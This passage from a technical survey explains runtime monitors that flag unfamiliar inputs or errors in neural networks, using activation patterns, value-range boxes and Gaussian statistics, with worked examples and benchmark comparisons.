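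This criterion does not count the errors that the monitor misses. On MNIST, $\gamma = 2$ is best by this criterion because its alarms are the most reliable, but it catches the fewest errors. An engineer could instead weigh missed errors against false alarms. Lowering $\gamma$ from 2 to 1 catches another 25 errors per 10,000 images and adds 116 false alarms, or about five for each extra error caught. Lowering it from 1 to 0 catches another 38 errors and adds 527 false alarms, or about 14 for each. If a missed error is as bad as ten false alarms, $\gamma = 1$ is the best of the three.

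A radius from one network also means little for another. For the stop-sign monitor, a radius of 3 expands one pattern to 1,562 of the roughly 2.1 million possible 21-bit patterns. The 821 patterns around a recorded MNIST pattern are a far smaller share of the possibilities. The validation results hold in service only if the inputs stay similar, an assumption Cheng and colleagues state for the share of alarms that are real errors. In fog or at night, both the alarm rate and that share could be quite different.

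### Which neurons may differ

The Hamming distance counts every flip equally. A neuron that drops from 0.01 to 0 adds as much to the distance as one that drops from 10 to 0, although the first change could come from a slight difference in lighting.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* replaces the fixed radius with a calculation for each training image. It assumes that the numbers entering the network, or those leaving some earlier layer, may each change by up to a small amount $\Delta$. From this it computes a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $u_j$ for each monitored neuron $j$. With a threshold $c_j$ for the neuron, its bit becomes

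$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l_j > c_j \\ 0 & \text{if } u_j \le c_j \\ \text{-} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the dash again allows either value. The set therefore grows only in the neurons that a small disturbance could switch. A pattern such as 1--0 stands for four patterns, but the diagram does not become larger, since it simply leaves out the questions about the two middle bits.

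In a laboratory test, a network steered a vehicle around a race track while a monitor checked for unusual conditions. With this kind of enlargement, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. These figures are only indirect evidence for on/off patterns, because the paper also applies the calculation to references made of value ranges and does not state which kind produced them. Some of the monitors in the test raised no false alarms but hardly any genuine ones.

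*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) also leaves some neurons free but describes each class with a single pattern. It fixes a neuron as on if the neuron was on for at least a share $\delta$ of the class's images, fixes it as off if it was on for at most $1 - \delta$ of them, and otherwise leaves it free. Suppose three images of a class have the patterns 110, 100 and 101. With $\delta = 1$, only the first neuron is fixed, and the class pattern 1-- matches all three images as well as 111, which never occurred. With $\delta = 0.6$, the pattern becomes 100 and excludes two of the three images it came from. One pattern per class takes almost no memory, but it cannot represent a class whose images fall into several groups. The paper's main purpose is to state properties that verification programs can check before deployment.

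Two inputs can be very different even when the Hamming distance between their patterns is small. *The Space Between* (2025) shows that in a ReLU network, two regions of inputs can be closer to each other in Hamming distance than to the region between them. For example, a network might take a single number $x$ as its input. Its first layer computes $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts both from 1 and applies ReLU. This neuron is on for $x = 0$ and off for both $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, so a monitor that reads only this neuron gets the same pattern for $-2$ and $2$ but a different one for $0$.

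### Two bits per neuron

An engineer can retain some information about the size of an activation by dividing each neuron's values into more than two intervals. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* uses three thresholds $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$ for each neuron and encodes the four intervals, from lowest to highest, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Setting $c_1$ to minus infinity, $c_2$ to zero and $c_3$ to plus infinity leaves only two intervals, which correspond to off and on. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the lowest and highest recorded values, the code 10 means the activation lies within the recorded range.

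Using two bits per neuron doubles the number of variables the diagram needs, so a limit of about 200 variables allows about 100 neurons. It also undermines the enlargement step because, as Cheng and colleagues point out in the tutorial, the Hamming distance no longer has a physical interpretation. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, whereas 00 and 10, which have another interval between them, differ in only one. Flipping one bit of 10 would therefore add the more distant interval 00 and leave out the adjacent 01. The codes 000, 001, 011 and 111 would make the Hamming distance match the distance between intervals, but they need three variables per neuron.

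### Patterns in arrays

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, gave up the decision diagram, which they considered unworkable for modern networks. Their program keeps every recorded pattern as a row in an array. To check a new image, it compares the image's pattern with all the rows, using an operation called exclusive or (XOR) that yields 1 wherever two bits differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 give 00101, and the two ones mean a Hamming distance of 2. The smallest distance to any row is the image's suspicion score:

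$$d_{\min}(v) = \min_{u \in A} H(v, u)$$

where $v$ is the new pattern and $A$ is the set of recorded ones. The monitor raises an alarm if $d_{\min}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

For the same recorded patterns and $\tau = \gamma$, this rule makes the same decisions as the enlarged set of 2018. A lookup in the diagram takes the same time however many patterns the set contains, but the diagram can become too large to build. The array can hold patterns of any length, and its size is easy to predict. For example, 50,000 patterns of 512 bits fit into 3.2 megabytes. However, the program has to compare each new image's pattern with all 50,000. Graphics processors can make this fast enough because they carry out many comparisons in parallel. The distance also measures how unusual a pattern is, and engineers can change the threshold without rebuilding anything.

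Olber and colleagues' conference slides describe a separate store for each layer and class, for example a ball tree, which groups nearby patterns so that a search can skip most of them. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) still uses a decision diagram to store coarse descriptions of a system's past inputs, and adds each new input during operation. The diagram quickly narrows down the candidates, and an exhaustive search then removes those that are not really close. This was often faster than standard search methods that have to rebuild their index periodically.

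Olber and colleagues also extended the patterns to convolutional layers. They reduce each channel to its maximum, which worked better in their tests than the average. They then set the weakest $p$ percent of channels to 0 and the rest to 1. Zero would be a poor threshold because a single active position anywhere in the image makes a channel's maximum positive. With maxima of (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 0, 1.7) and $p = 60$, only the two strongest channels remain on, which gives the pattern 01001.

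Their theoretical argument for on/off patterns is based on how training works. When a ReLU neuron is off for an image, that image does not change the neuron's incoming weights, so the pattern shows which neurons learned from the image. They conclude that the size of the activations may be unnecessary. This doesn't follow, because two images can train the same neurons and still produce very different activations. The argument also assumes a threshold of zero, whereas the percentile threshold turns off channels that were active and did learn.

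### Benchmark results and later methods

Olber and colleagues tested how well their monitor recognises unfamiliar images, rather than errors. They used seven image collections, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In each experiment, they trained the network on one collection, tuned the monitor with a second and tested it with a third. Using a third collection matters because engineers cannot know in advance what kind of unfamiliar image will appear in use. A monitor tuned to tell clothing from digits might fail on photographs.

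The table gives averages over 308 such experiments. The AUROC measures how well a method separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations are from each class's average, and ODIN adjusts the network's confidence score to make unfamiliar images easier to distinguish.

| Method | AUROC, VGG | AUROC, ResNet | Time per image, VGG | Time per image, ResNet |
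|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns (best version) | 0.9137 | 0.8567 | 8 ms | 15 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 0.8836 | 0.8459 | 217 ms | 86 ms |
| ODIN | 0.8650 | 0.8561 | 10 ms | 28 ms |
| Plain confidence score | 0.7615 | 0.7615 | 2 ms | 7 ms |

The patterns clearly led on VGG but were level with ODIN on ResNet, where the difference of 0.0006 is too small to be meaningful, especially as Olber and colleagues picked the versions for this comparison by their accuracy in the same experiments. The results behind these averages also varied widely between collections. For VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the patterns reached 0.8359 and ODIN 0.9152. For those trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, the patterns reached 0.9289 and the Mahalanobis method 0.8434.

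The monitor needs careful tuning. Olber and colleagues report in their *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023) that no single layer or setting was best for all collections. For a VGG network trained on Fashion-MNIST, they read one layer with two values of the percentile $p$. With $p = 30$, the monitor separated clothing from digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. With $p = 90$, the figures were 64% and 79%. Tuning the monitor on noise would have made it worse at detecting digits. The final versions therefore combine several layers, up to nine, chosen by an automatic search. This search needs examples of unfamiliar images, whereas the radius of the 2018 monitor can be set with familiar images alone.

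Olber and four co-authors applied the same idea to object detectors in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (2023) and tested it on three types of detector. On/off patterns led in the 308 image-classification experiments, but only among the methods available at the time, and papers on newer methods have since claimed better results. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) replaces the on/off states with graded ones and reports substantially better detection of out-of-distribution images. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür and colleagues (2025) separate the part of the activations that decides the class from the part that has little effect on it. They found the second part more useful for detecting inputs very unlike the training data and the first more useful for inputs only slightly different, and they claim the best results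 so far on several standard benchmarks. Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, so it is hard to tell by how much these methods would beat on/off patterns in Olber and colleagues' experiments.

On/off patterns can also be a first step in building other references. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* uses them to sort the training images of each class into groups. In fully connected networks, it groups images whose patterns have a small Hamming distance. In convolutional networks, it replaces each bit with the fraction of positions at which a channel is active, so that a slight shift of the object in the image has little effect on the grouping. The monitor then records the lowest and highest values within each group and checks new images against these ranges instead of the patterns.

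## References made of value ranges

An on/off pattern records whether a neuron was active but not how strongly. If a neuron never exceeded 0.6 on the training data but outputs 40 for a new image, its bit is 1 in both cases, so a monitor that uses only patterns cannot detect the change. A reference made of value ranges stores the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on known data, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new activation falls outside its neuron's range.

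### The box and its check

For two neurons, the two ranges mark out a rectangle. Researchers speak of a box whatever the number of neurons. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues define the range of neuron $i$ in the monitored layer as

$$m_i = \min_{x \in D} f_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x \in D} f_i(x) + \delta$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded inputs, $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation for input $x$, and $\delta$ is a small margin that engineers can tune. The monitor accepts a new input only if every activation lies between its $m_i$ and $M_i$. One neuron outside its range is enough for an alarm.

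Wu and colleagues give an example with five recorded vectors: (0.6, 0.2), (1.0, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0). Without a margin, the box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new vector (1.03, 0.5) falls outside the box, but a margin of 0.05 would include it.

A fixed margin affects neurons unequally. Adding 0.05 at each end doubles the range of a neuron that varies between 0 and 0.1 but makes no practical difference to one that varies between 0 and 50. Engineers can avoid this by widening every range by the same percentage.

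A box for a layer of 84 neurons consists of 168 numbers, however many images it describes. The check needs at most two comparisons per neuron, so its running time grows in proportion to the layer's size. *Outside the Box* points out that a program can build the box one image at a time, widening a range whenever a value falls outside it, so it never has to hold all the recorded values in memory. Unlike the original on/off patterns, boxes work with any non-linear function.

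### Two origins in 2019

According to the tutorial, two groups had the idea independently at about the same time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network developed by Audi that uses camera images to compute the next point a car should drive to and its orientation there. To prove statements about the network's steering, they needed bounds on the activations in a late layer. Bounds that hold for every conceivable image would also cover images that no camera on a road could produce, so they used each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data, which give a range such as −0.1 to 0.6. The proof is valid only as long as the activations stay within these ranges, so the car needs a monitor to check them while it drives. They considered such a monitor useful even without a proof, because an unusually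 high or low activation can indicate gaps in the training data or a car that has left its ODD.

In *Outside the Box*, which appeared later the same year, Thomas Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling wanted instead to detect images of classes that the network had never learned. Their monitor keeps separate boxes for each class. They also proposed the most important refinement of the method, using several small boxes per class instead of one large one.

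### Empty space, and clustering as a remedy

A box contains every recorded vector, but it can also contain large regions where nothing was recorded. In the two-neuron example of Wu and colleagues, a single box around the four correctly classified vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71) has an area of

$$(0.79 - 0.078) \times (0.71 - 0.062) \approx 0.461.$$

Two boxes, one around the low pair and one around the high pair, have areas of 0.0144 and 0.01. Together they cover about 5% of the large box, and the rest is empty. The input (0.14, 0.13) is accepted because it lies inside the low box. The input (0.58, 0.56) lies in the empty part and is rejected, although the single large box would have accepted it.

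The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. Suppose two groups of vectors each occupy half of every neuron's range. Their boxes together fill half of the large box when there are two neurons, but only about two trillionths of it when there are 40.

To find such groups automatically, both *Outside the Box* and Wu and colleagues use k-means, a standard clustering method. It divides the vectors into $k$ groups so that each vector is close to the mean of its group. The sum of the squared distances to these means, called the inertia, measures how tight the groups are. The program starts with one group and adds more until

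$$1 - \frac{\text{inertia}_{k+1}}{\text{inertia}_k} < \tau$$

that is, until one more group would reduce the inertia by less than a chosen share $\tau$ (tau). It then builds a box around each group.

For the four vectors above, the inertia is 0.674 with one group, 0.025 with two, 0.010 with three and zero with four. The second group reduces the inertia by 96%, and the third reduces what remains by 61%. With $\tau = 0.8$, the program stops at two groups and produces the two small boxes. With $\tau = 0.07$, it continues until every vector has its own box. A box around a single vector has no width, so the monitor would reject (0.14, 0.13) and almost every other new input. Real data sets have thousands of vectors per class, and there the improvement from each further group shrinks much sooner, so a small $\tau$ can be reasonable.

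In the verification study, Cheng and colleagues found that a plain box was commonly too coarse for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose two neurons produced (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). The box accepts (0.9, 0.1), although the two neurons never differed in the recorded values. Storing the range of their difference, here from 0 to 0, excludes it. For $d$ neurons, this adds only $d - 1$ ranges. However, the order of the neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so it is largely a matter of chance whether two related neurons are neighbours.

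Octagons add such constraints for every pair of neurons. They fit the data more tightly than boxes, but storage and checking time grow with the square of the number of neurons. In a test on handwritten digits in *Outside the Box*, box monitors on four layers took 2 seconds and an octagon monitor on one layer took 121 seconds. The boxes also detected more unknown digits and raised fewer false alarms, though they had the advantage of three extra layers. The paper also tried balls, but they were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while some neurons vary much more than others.

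### Tests with withheld classes

To test their monitor, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling trained each network on only some of a data set's classes, then ran the network on test images from all of them. A network that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 must misclassify every 7, so the monitor should raise an alarm for each one. They varied the number of known classes from two to all but one, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign data set.

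They compared boxes with two simpler monitors. One used on/off patterns from the last hidden layer. The other rejected an answer when the network's confidence was below 0.9 or 0.99. This threshold is also a kind of box on the output layer, one that runs from the threshold to 1 for the predicted class and has no limits for the other classes. A person chooses this range, whereas the other boxes come from data.

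The confidence threshold did poorly when the network knew only a few classes, even though the researchers had made it stricter for such cases. With three known kinds of clothing, the network tended to assign a fourth kind to one of the three with high confidence, or at least to rule one of them out completely. For two classes, the researchers had raised the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 because the winning confidence can never be lower than 0.5.

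They also built a second set of boxes that included the test images of the known classes, to imitate a reference that already covers all the normal variation within a class. The false alarms necessarily disappeared, because the monitor was now checking images from its own reference. However, it often detected almost as many unknown images as before, because the additional data had made the boxes larger without letting in many unknown inputs.

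The table shows the average running times on a laptop.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the training vectors | 158.8 s | 198.1 s | 168.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Building the boxes | 7.6 s | 14.3 s | 15.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Checking all test images | 2.1 s | 4.4 s | 5.6 s | 9.2 s |

On MNIST, the check took about 0.2 milliseconds per image for four layers, while the on/off monitor took about 1.7 milliseconds for one layer. *Outside the Box* also reports build times of 8 seconds for boxes and 48 for patterns, but the 8 seconds appear to leave out the clustering. With clustering included, the boxes took longer to build than the patterns. This matters little in practice, since engineers build the reference only once.

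Monitoring several layers improved detection in some cases. The monitor accepted an image only if it passed the check at every monitored layer, so adding a layer could add alarms but not remove them. On MNIST, most of the additional alarms were correct. The last hidden layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many of the digit classes, but when it had been trained on only a few, monitoring the layers together detected more than monitoring any one of them.

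### How much data a box needs

The traffic-sign monitor needed different settings from the others because it had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which made its boxes too small. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling raised $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.3, which gave fewer and larger boxes, and then enlarged each box by 10%.

A short calculation shows why small classes are a problem. Suppose a box covers $m$ images of a class, and a new image comes from the same source. For any one neuron, each of the $m + 1$ activations is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds all the recorded values with probability $1/(m+1)$. The probability that it lies below all of them is the same. With $d$ neurons, the probability of at least one violation is therefore at most

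$$\frac{2d}{m+1}.$$

This upper limit is 1.3% for 6,000 images of a digit and a layer of 40 neurons. It is about 18% for the traffic signs, with about 900 images per class on average and a layer of 84 neurons. Clustering raises the limit because each box then contains fewer images. The real false-alarm rate can also exceed the calculated limit, since the network was fitted to the recorded images and may respond differently to new ones.

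Enlarging the boxes reduces these false alarms. Engineers can compute how much a box would have to grow to include each image outside the boxes, then choose a percentage that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. In an MNIST experiment with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by about 9% removed all false alarms. The researchers derived that percentage from the same images they used to measure the result, so new images could still cause false alarms.

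The vector's distance from the box also helps explain a false alarm. According to *Outside the Box*, if the vector lies just outside, the box is too tight and engineers should enlarge it. If it lies far outside, the network has processed the image in a way that never occurred in training, which suggests the training data are incomplete. Enlarging the box enough to include that vector would also let in many unfamiliar inputs.

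Another option is to tolerate a few violations. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method that selects only neurons whose sums, before the non-linear function, were always positive or always negative for a class. It stores one bound for each of these neurons and raises an alarm only if more than a set number of them violate their bounds. This makes the monitor less sensitive to a single unusual neuron, but it can miss an anomaly that affects only one or two.

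### Accept, reject or uncertain

Wu and colleagues also build boxes around the activations they recorded from the network's mistakes. The monitor checks the predicted class's boxes for both correct answers and errors, then returns one of three verdicts.

| Inside a box of correct answers | Inside a box of errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | uncertain |
| no | yes | reject |
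| no | no | reject |

In the two-neuron example, the two misclassified inputs give a third box, from 0.289 to 0.389 on the first neuron and from 0.281 to 0.381 on the second. This box overlaps neither box of correct answers, so the monitor can never return "uncertain". The monitor would reject a new input at (0.3, 0.3) even without the third box, because that point lies outside both boxes of correct answers.

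The error box matters when the boxes of correct answers are too large. For example, a single box around the four correct vectors would contain the whole error box, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for (0.3, 0.3). Without the error box, it would accept that input. It would still accept (0.58, 0.56), because no recorded error lies near that point. Error boxes therefore reveal excess space only where the network made mistakes in training.

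Frequent "uncertain" verdicts have two possible causes. The boxes may be too coarse, or the network may produce similar activations for right and wrong answers, which Wu and colleagues call poor separability. Engineers can find out which by reducing $\tau$ to make the boxes smaller. If the overlap disappears, the boxes were too coarse. If it remains, the fault lies in the network, and changing the monitor will not correct it. The test becomes unreliable when the boxes are very small, since boxes that each contain a single vector will hardly ever overlap, however badly the network separates the classes.

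### Measuring the empty space

According to Wu and colleagues, *Outside the Box* did not examine how $\tau$ affects the monitor's performance. To study this, they introduced clustering coverage, the share of the large box that the small boxes take up.

Their example uses the five vectors from above, whose large box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 1.0. The program divides each side into as many equal parts as there are vectors, which gives $5 \times 5 = 25$ cells. Clustering produces two groups:

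- (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8), with a tall, narrow box that touches 4 cells
- (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3), with a wide, flat box that touches 3 cells

The clustering coverage is therefore

$$\frac{4 + 3}{25} = 0.28.$$

This overstates the space that the small boxes occupy, because a cell counts in full even if a box covers only part of it. By area, the two boxes fill 12.5% of the large one. But a rough count is enough for comparing settings, which is the measure's purpose. The coverage is 1 with one box and 0.28 with two, and it would be 0.2 if each of the five vectors had its own box. Almost all the reduction comes from the first split, and further splits mainly make the monitor stricter towards new inputs.

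A real layer can have a huge number of cells, such as $6000^{10}$ for 6,000 vectors and 10 neurons. To avoid going through them all, the program can count the parts a box touches along each neuron's range and multiply these counts. It leaves out neurons whose activation never changed. Adding up the cells of all boxes gives an upper limit, because boxes can overlap. Wu and colleagues also get a lower limit by subtracting the overlap of each pair of boxes. In their experiments, the two limits differed by less than 0.1%.

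They found that the coverage hardly changed when $\tau$ was close to 0 or 1, and that most of the change occurred in between. A simple search can find the ends of this middle interval. Engineers then only need to try settings within it and choose among them based on the monitor's actual performance.

### Digits against clothing

Wu and colleagues tested their monitors on 10,000 digits from MNIST, which the network was trained to classify, and 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which were unfamiliar to it. They built one monitor for each combination of the ten digits, the last four layers and twelve values of $\tau$, for a total of 480. Building the monitors took 2,473 seconds on a laptop, and testing them took 85 seconds.

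At the output layer, the monitors raised very few false alarms on digits but accepted many images of clothing when $\tau$ was large. They detected more of the clothing at smaller values of $\tau$. In most cases, the number of accepted digits began to fall only when $\tau$ was below about 0.1. Over most of the range, then, the space that a smaller $\tau$ removed from the boxes contained almost no digits. In most cases, there were no "uncertain" verdicts, or they disappeared at small values of $\tau$. The monitors for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9 were exceptions, as their performance did not depend on $\tau$.

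Because the classes differ so much, Wu and colleagues recommend a separate $\tau$ for each class, each layer, and each of the two sets of boxes. In their comparison, choosing settings class by class always achieved a higher F1 score (which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unknown inputs detected) than using one setting for all classes. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the possible combinations include using the same setting for every class. The best combination therefore can't score lower than the best single setting on the data used to choose them. A fair comparison would need data that wasn't used to choose the settings.

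The experiment is also easy, because pictures of shoes and shirts look very different from handwritten digits. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration for using Fashion-MNIST as the only kind of unfamiliar input for a digit network, and the same criticism applies here. The results show that boxes can separate digits from clothing, but they give little evidence of how boxes would handle a blurred digit or a letter. The withheld classes in *Outside the Box* are a harder test, because an unknown digit has the same size, background and style as the known ones.

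Wu and colleagues also advise engineers to check, once the "uncertain" verdicts have disappeared, whether reducing $\tau$ further leads to more alarms on unknown inputs but also to fewer accepted familiar ones. If it does, the boxes can no longer separate the two. The boxes may be the wrong shape for these activations, or the network may mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same region, where no reference could separate them.

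Box monitors are now available as ready-made software. *Implemented Monitors*, in the documentation for the neural network monitoring tool Monitizer, lists one with two settings: which layers to read and the clustering threshold.

### Box monitors for object detectors

In object detection, "box" usually means the bounding box that the detector draws around an object. A box monitor checks the activations for each bounding box against the value ranges stored for the object's class.

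In *BAM* (2024), short for box abstraction monitors, Wu and colleagues extended the method to object detectors. The monitor works with a finished detector, while leading methods for recognising unfamiliar objects required changes to the detector's architecture and complicated additions to its training. To build the reference, they clustered the object vectors from the fully connected layers of Faster R-CNN and enclosed each cluster in a box. If the vector of a newly detected object lies outside all the boxes for its class, the monitor treats the object as unfamiliar.

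VOS, one of the methods *BAM* competes with, generates artificial unfamiliar examples during training to teach the detector the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar objects. A box monitor's familiar region can have a more irregular shape because it consists of separate boxes with gaps between them. A detector may need this flexibility, since cars seen from behind and from the side can produce quite different vectors, and a vector halfway between the two groups might not belong to a car.

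According to the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, *BAM* performed strongly with minimal additional computation. The tests covered Faster R-CNN detectors of two sizes and images from KITTI, BDD100K (a large collection of driving scenes) and COCO (photographs of everyday objects). It is plausible that *BAM* adds little computation. In common versions of Faster R-CNN, the fully connected layers have 1,024 neurons, so checking an object against one box takes at most 2,048 comparisons, while computing one such layer from another of the same size takes about a million multiplications.

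The group also tried box monitors on YOLO detectors, but its later work puts more weight on the detector itself and on the test data. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a detector reports an unknown object as a known one, for example a deer as a pedestrian. They found that standard test collections were unreliable, because about 13% of the objects detected in images that supposedly contained no known classes did belong to known classes. A monitor that correctly accepted such an object would have been marked wrong.

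He and colleagues then trained the detector further on images of unknown objects that resemble the known ones, so that it would stop reporting them. Together with a monitor that filters the remaining detections, this reduced such errors by roughly 90% on BDD100K. Much of the improvement came from the extra training, so the result is not evidence for boxes in particular, though it suggests that a monitor works better behind a detector that has learned to ignore similar-looking objects. The drawback is that engineers have to change the network, which *BAM* avoided, and then record the activations again.

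### From a yes-or-no answer to a score

A plain box monitor cannot distinguish an input just outside a box from one far away. In the example of Wu and colleagues, the rejected vector (0.58, 0.56) misses the high box by 0.11 for the first neuron and 0.05 for the second, a distance of about 0.12. A vector at (5, 5) would also be rejected, with nothing to show that it is much farther away. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score that measures distance from the boxes. Engineers can then choose an alarm threshold after building the reference and compare the monitor with other methods by AUROC, which requires a score. The paper also extends box monitors to convolutional layers and reports strong results on several benchmarks and network architectures.

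*LoRA-BAM* (2025) also applies boxes to language models that developers have fine-tuned for a special subject and that become unreliable on questions outside it. Developers often do this fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The monitor clusters the activations that the fine-tuning questions produce in the added parts and puts a box around each cluster. It then enlarges each box according to how much the activations in its cluster vary, and flags any question whose activations fall outside all the boxes.

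## References made of distances, distributions and learned classifiers

A box has to contain every recorded value, so one odd training image can stretch it. Suppose a neuron's activations for 5,999 images of a class lie evenly between 0 and 1, and one more image produces an activation of 8. The range then extends to 8, so the monitor will accept a value of 5, even though no recorded value is close to it. Many monitors instead store a statistical description of the recorded values, compute a score for how unusual a new input is, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Such a monitor may reject some of the inputs used to build its reference.

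### The three-sigma rule

The simplest score is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations an activation lies from the average. Cheng and colleagues describe it in their tutorial. For neuron $i$ and input $x$,

$$z_i = \frac{f_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the neuron's recorded activations. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), 99.73% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean. The three-sigma rule therefore accepts z-scores from −3 to 3. The reference consists of two numbers per neuron, as many as a box needs, but the odd image hardly affects it. In the example above, the upper limit is 1.37 without that image and 1.41 with it.

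The figure of 99.73% is misleading, because it applies to a single neuron and a layer has many. If 40 independent Gaussian neurons each stay inside their range for 99.73% of familiar inputs, the share of familiar inputs with at least one neuron outside is

$$1 - 0.9973^{40} \approx 0.10.$$

If each of 40 independent neurons leaves its range on 0.27% of familiar inputs, a monitor that rejects an input when any one of them does so would raise a false alarm on about one familiar input in ten. With 84 neurons, it would be one in five. Real neurons are rarely independent, so the rate for 40 of them can be anywhere from 0.27%, if they always leave their ranges together, to 10.8%, if no two ever do. Widening the ranges to 3.66 standard deviations would reduce the rate to 1% for 40 independent neurons, but the monitor would also accept more unfamiliar values.

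The figure also depends on the bell curve. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality promises only that

$$P(|X - \mu| < k\sigma) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

which for $k = 3$ is 88.9%. Up to 11.1% of familiar inputs could then fall outside the range of each neuron, and for 40 neurons these shares add up to more than 100%, so the inequality gives no useful limit for the layer. To guarantee a rate of at most 10% in this way, engineers would have to extend every range to 20 standard deviations.

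ReLU neurons often output exactly zero, so their outputs can be far from a bell curve. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for 95% of the images of a class and 10 for the rest. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 2.18, so the upper limit is about 7.0. The neuron would then be outside its range for 5% of familiar images, nearly 20 times the share expected under a bell curve.

### Counting the neurons outside their ranges

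Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, avoid most of these false alarms by tolerating some violations. For each class and neuron, they store the mean and standard deviation of its activation and set a narrow range of about two standard deviations on either side of the mean. The monitor raises an alarm only if more than a set number of neurons are outside their ranges for the predicted class.

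With 40 independent Gaussian neurons, about 84% of familiar inputs have at least one neuron outside its two-sigma range, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every violation would be useless. Only 0.9% have more than five neurons outside their ranges. A monitor that tolerates five violations would raise far fewer false alarms than the three-sigma rule, even though its two-sigma ranges are narrower.

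Engineers can't use this calculation to set the number of neurons allowed outside their ranges, because related neurons tend to leave their ranges together. Hashemi and colleagues choose the number from data, for example by letting a given share of familiar inputs pass. They also suggest using noisy images or an unrelated data set as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. If the monitor reads several layers, each layer has its own limit, and exceeding any one of these limits triggers an alarm.

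A neuron far outside its range counts the same as one just past the limit, so the monitor can miss an extreme change that affects only a few neurons. A box would catch such a change.

To check the Gaussian assumption, Hashemi and colleagues plotted the activations of one randomly chosen neuron from each of three layers in four networks. Some of the twelve plots fitted a bell curve very well and others clearly did not. The team concluded that the values were closer to a Gaussian distribution than to a uniform one. This is a weak test, but the monitor doesn't rely heavily on the assumption, since the permitted number of violations is set from data.

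Hashemi and colleagues compared their Gaussian monitor with the boxes of *Outside the Box*, using the same networks and withholding classes in the same way. In each experiment they adjusted the permitted number of violations until both monitors had similar false-alarm rates, then compared how many unknown images each detected. The Gaussian monitor did about as well or better in most cases, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because the Gaussian monitor treats each neuron separately, while clustered boxes partly capture which values occur together. Hashemi and colleagues also acknowledge that both monitors sometimes detected few unknown images or raised many false alarms, which would be a problem in industrial use.

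The next table shows their results for MNIST when the monitor reads different hidden layers. Layer 8 is the closest to the output.

| Layers read | Unknown digits detected | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 and 7 | 77.0% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 73.0% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% |

The last column needs care. Hashemi and colleagues call it the false-alarm rate but define it as a share of all alarms, so it depends on how many unknown digits the test contains. Suppose half the test images were unknown. The result for layer 6 would then mean that the monitor rejected about 3.9% of the familiar images. If only one input in a hundred were unknown, the same monitor would be wrong in about 85% of its alarms. (The paper also calls the measure a type 1 error, which normally means the share of familiar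 inputs that a test rejects. In that case the rate would not depend on the mix.)

### Gaussian ranges inside clusters

A mean and a standard deviation describe one group of values well, but a class may produce several groups. The two-neuron example from Wu and colleagues has a low group and a high group. The first neuron's four activations have a mean of 0.445 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the two-sigma range runs from −0.16 to 1.05. This range is wider than a plain box, and it accepts every value in the gap between the groups.

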